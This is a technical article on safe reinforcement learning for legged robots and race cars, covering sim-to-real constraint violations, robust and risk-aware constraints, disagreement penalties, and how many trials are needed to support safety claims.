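Widening the parameter range does not always solve the problem. As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter on the simulated car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the car still broke its limit, because no throttle setting can make up for missing tyre physics. Very wide ranges also tend to make a policy overly conservative in all conditions, which Kim and colleagues describe as a well-known problem.

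### When the robot runs a different network

KAIST's constraints bind only the teacher network, while the robot runs the student that copies it. The student's training minimises

$$\|\bar a - a\|^2 + \|\bar l - l\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the teacher's action, $l$ is the teacher's compressed description of its surroundings, and the bars mark the student's versions.

An error that takes a joint past its limit therefore counts no more than an equal error in the safe direction. In KAIST's set-up, a joint's target is its normal position plus 0.4 times the network's output, so if the student's output is off by 0.1, the target moves by 0.04 radians. If the teacher had kept the target 0.02 radians inside the limit, that error could put the student's target 0.02 radians outside it.

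Unlike the teacher, the student also has to act before it has enough information to identify the surface under it. Suppose the teacher would output 0.2 on ice and 0.8 on dry ground, and the student's sensor history fits both surfaces equally well. The output with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, which the teacher would not produce on either surface and which might make the foot slide on ice.

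No published measurement isolates this effect. The limits Raibo kept outdoors apply to joints, which the student senses directly, while foot slip and foot clearance depend on ground that it has to infer. An easy check would be to run the finished student in the simulator, where all eleven costs are available, before putting it on the machine.

### Limits that nobody can measure

Raibo's sensors could verify only three of its eleven limits. On their quadruped, As and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a limit on joint angles, which the robot measures accurately without filtering or estimation. On their race car, they used motion-capture cameras and estimated the speed with a low-pass filter, which smooths out short peaks.

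A robot can also miss a violation if it records a quantity too rarely. Raibo's policy acts 100 times a second, but its motor controller updates the torque 4,000 times a second. A log with one reading per policy step would skip 39 of every 40 torque values, and a brief overload could fall between two readings. If the simulator also checks the torque limit only once per policy step, training misses these overloads too.

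### Stricter limits in training

The simplest remedy is to train with a limit of $d - m$ when the real one is $d$. The difficulty is choosing the margin $m$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives one for its own training method, large enough to cover errors in the estimated cost and in the direction of each update. More simulated runs make the margin smaller, but it doesn't include the difference between the simulator and the real robot. (The experiments also used fewer runs than the theory requires, as the paper acknowledges.)

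An engineer who expected ANYmal's sixteenfold increase and wanted a real violation rate of 1% would have to train the policy to a rate of about 0.06% in simulation. But the engineer can measure the ratio only by testing on the robot, and it may change with the policy.

For the real race car, As and colleagues cut the cost budget used in training to 7.5 and then to zero. The cost measured on the car fell but stayed above the limit, and with a zero budget the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint. A uniform margin also makes the robot cautious where the simulator is accurate. With its extra margin, KAIST's robot followed velocity commands less closely.

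### The worst of several simulators

A robust constraint replaces the average over simulators with the worst one:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_C^{\,p}(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of possible physics and $J_C^{\,p}$ is the expected cost under physics $p$. Mankowitz and colleagues used three altered versions of each simulator. The simulated robot acted in the normal version, and at every step the program also calculated where the same action would have led in the others. It took the highest predicted future cost and used that to update the Lagrange multiplier. A further variant also assumed the worst case for the reward.

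The table gives averages over six simulated tasks, with physics that the policies had not been trained on. D4PG and DMPO are the two learning algorithms that were modified.

| Method | D4PG: return | D4PG: cost over limit | DMPO: return | DMPO: cost over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case constraint | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case constraint and reward | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

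Robustness did not reduce reward on average, probably because unfamiliar physics also hurts an ordinary policy's task performance. In one walking task, though, the cost ended far below its limit, a sign that the policy was too cautious. The method also reduced the amount by which costs exceeded their limits but did not eliminate it. The limits were 0.1 and 0.115 in the tasks the paper describes in detail, so the remaining excess was about as large as the limit itself.

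Much of the theory assumes that the worst-case physics can change at every step, so the floor could be icy at one step and the robot overloaded at the next. No real robot faces that, and guarding against it wastes performance. But *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that without this assumption, finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. The paper applies the worst case to the highest cost in a run instead of the total, so low costs during the rest of the run can't offset a high peak.

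In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the policy to meet its limits under every one of a finite sample of possible physics models, rather than in the full worst case. They report safe learning in simulation and on real robots. *TCRL* (2026) trains for disturbances that are linked from one step to the next, such as the errors of a drifting sensor.

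### Penalising disagreement between simulators

The method in *SPiDR* keeps ordinary domain randomisation but raises the cost wherever the simulators disagree. It rests on a bound:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}\left[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s,a)\right].$$

$D$ is the distance between the next states in simulation and in reality, and $L$ measures how sharply future cost can change with the state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is $99L$, so small errors at each step can add up to a large excess.

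Nobody knows $D$ without real data. As and colleagues therefore give the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different physics and add up the variance of their predictions over every component of the next state. If $v$ is this sum, the training cost becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

This $\lambda$ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. For a pole on a cart, $v$ is highest near the upright position, where a small difference in physics determines which way the pole falls. The policy learns to spend less time in such states.

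The weakness is that simulators can all make the same error, as in the two-action example, and $v$ would not reflect it. The safety guarantee assumes that reality lies close to the simulated range and that $\lambda$ is large enough.

#### The race car and the quadruped

The most direct evidence for any of these remedies comes from the two real tests, in which As and colleagues ran five trials on a remote-controlled car and ten on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of touching an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. The Go1 had to follow velocity commands, with a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range.

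Both machines met their limits in simulation with plain domain randomisation but broke them by a wide margin in reality. The disagreement penalty kept both within their limits. Switching to PPO did not change the Go1 result.

The Go1 lost about as much reward in the move to hardware with the penalty as without it. The car did better with the penalty, because the policy trained without it drove too fast and overshot the goal. Training with the penalty took only slightly longer, such as 33 minutes instead of 30 for a task using camera images. Eight simulators were enough in the tests that varied their number.

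The penalty weight needs tuning on the real machine. The recommended procedure starts with a high $\lambda$ and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run should be safe if the starting value is high enough, but the final value depends on real data, so the engineer must again adjust a weight by trial and error.

### Limits on the worst runs

To deal with the averaging itself, an engineer can limit the average cost of the worst runs only. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the worst share $\alpha$ of runs with total cost $C$, the constraint is

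$$\min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, C - z)\right] \right\} \le d.$$

The policy with a cost of 500 in one run out of 20 fails a limit of 25, because its worst 5% of runs average 500. A policy with a cost of 25 in every run passes. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average.

To prevent rare bad runs, the robot must give up reward in ordinary ones. Training also has less to learn from. With 4,096 simulated runs, about 205 inform the constraint when $\alpha$ is 5%, but only four do when it is 0.1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that learning tended to stall when the constraint limited the probability of any violation during a run, possibly because the signal was so sparse. Its experiments instead used a cumulative cost that rises near the edge of the safe region.

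A tail limit also can't protect against an event that never happens in the simulator. RAMU, an earlier method, applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the physics, giving more weight to bad possibilities. With RAMU, the real Go1 robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed because it trained in a single simulator, and suggest combining it with domain randomisation.

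### How much testing a claim needs

If a robot fails independently in a share $p$ of trials, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%. For small $p$, the solution is close to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table gives exact values for some of the clean records reported so far, assuming the trials were independent and not selected for their results.

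| Test | Clean trials | Failure rates up to this remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle robot's joint-angle limits, recorded flips | 3 | 63% |
| Changan SUV crossing an intersection | 9 | 28% |
| Unitree Go1 staying upright, *SPiDR* | 10 | 26% |
| Tachyon 3 standing up | 19 | 15% |
| Volvo with DiDi's system, traffic scenarios | 32 | 9% |
| Needed to show a rate below 1% | 300 | 1% |

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a team that sees one needs roughly 470 trials to make the 1% claim. Comparing two methods takes even more trials. If the penalty method fails in 2% of runs and the constraint method in 1%, a team would need about 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

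Counting time steps instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A robot that acts 100 times a second takes 150,000 steps in 25 minutes. If it breaks a limit on 300 of them, its violation rate is 0.2%. But if each violation lasts half a second, those 300 steps are six separate events, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.44%.

For vehicles, distance takes the place of trials, so after $D$ kilometres without an event, rates of up to $3/D$ per kilometre remain possible. A car would need to drive 6,000 kilometres without a crash to show that it crashes less often than once per 2,000 kilometres, the estimated rate for drunk teenagers. For a kind of crash that happens once per 100 million kilometres, it would need 300 million. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take 30 years to cover that distance, and any software update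 that changed the driving would cast doubt on whether the earlier kilometres still counted as evidence. If each of the 32 scenarios with the Volvo covered 200 metres, the total would be 6.4 kilometres, and a failure rate as high as one per 2.1 kilometres would remain possible.

#### Testing a policy before it runs

A team that already has a safe controller on the real machine can get some of the evidence from that controller's records. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) estimates a new policy's cost from the existing controller's runs. If the new policy is twice as likely as the controller to choose a recorded action, the costs that follow count double. These factors multiply from step to step, so ten such actions in a row give a weight of 1,024. The method works well only when the new policy behaves similarly to the controller.

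The new policy takes over only once an upper bound on its cost falls below the limit. When the spread between runs dominates, the number of runs needed grows roughly as

$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted costs, and $s$ is the gap between the limit and the policy's real expected cost. Halving the gap quadruples the testing. An inaccurate simulator doesn't invalidate the test, but it can produce policies with little or no gap. A stricter limit in training pays off here, since it can leave a larger gap.

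Tangri and Calliess have tested this only in simulation, using a second simulator in place of the real world. They capped the total chance of ever running an unsafe policy, across all updates, at 10%. The method stayed within its limits in all three tasks and earned more reward than the *SPiDR* method, which was also safe but needed its penalty tuned for each task. Two of the tasks allowed up to 10 million steps of "real" data, or about 56 hours on a robot that acts 50 times a second. The guarantee also assumes that the machine's dynamics stay the same, but they would change as its joints wear.

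### What a hardware report should contain

Most of the missing information would cost little to publish. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* put its policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small drone, but it describes the hardware results in words and video, with no number of trials or violation rate. A useful entry would read something like this invented one:

The robot walked 300 times for 30 seconds under the deployed network, on dry tiles, with no added load and no run-time filter active. At least one of its twelve joints exceeded 20 newton-metres on 0.4% of the unfiltered readings, which were taken 1,000 times a second. In simulation, under the same commands, the rate was 0.1%. On the robot, the rate in the worst run was 3%, the highest torque was 27 newton-metres, and the longest breach lasted 40 milliseconds. The robot figures include the two runs in which it fell.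 Foot slip had a limit in training but was not measured.

That is two and a half hours of walking. Readers can compare the record with another robot's because it includes how the team counted violations. The peak and the worst run provide information that the average leaves out. If a run-time filter is active, the report should include how often it changed an action. It should also disclose whether anyone adjusted a penalty or limit after seeing the real robot move, and include results from separate runs made after the last adjustment.

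To find the cause of a breach, a team can measure the same constraint costs in four settings: the teacher in its training simulator, the student in that simulator, the student in a different simulator, and the student on the robot. A jump between the first two settings suggests a problem with the imitation, and a jump at the third suggests that the policy depends on the details of one simulator. If the costs rise only on the robot, the likely causes are physics that both simulators lack, conditions outside the training range, or the sensors. To show how much the constraints contributed, the team should also test a policy trained with well-tuned penalties in the same runs on the same robot, in random order.
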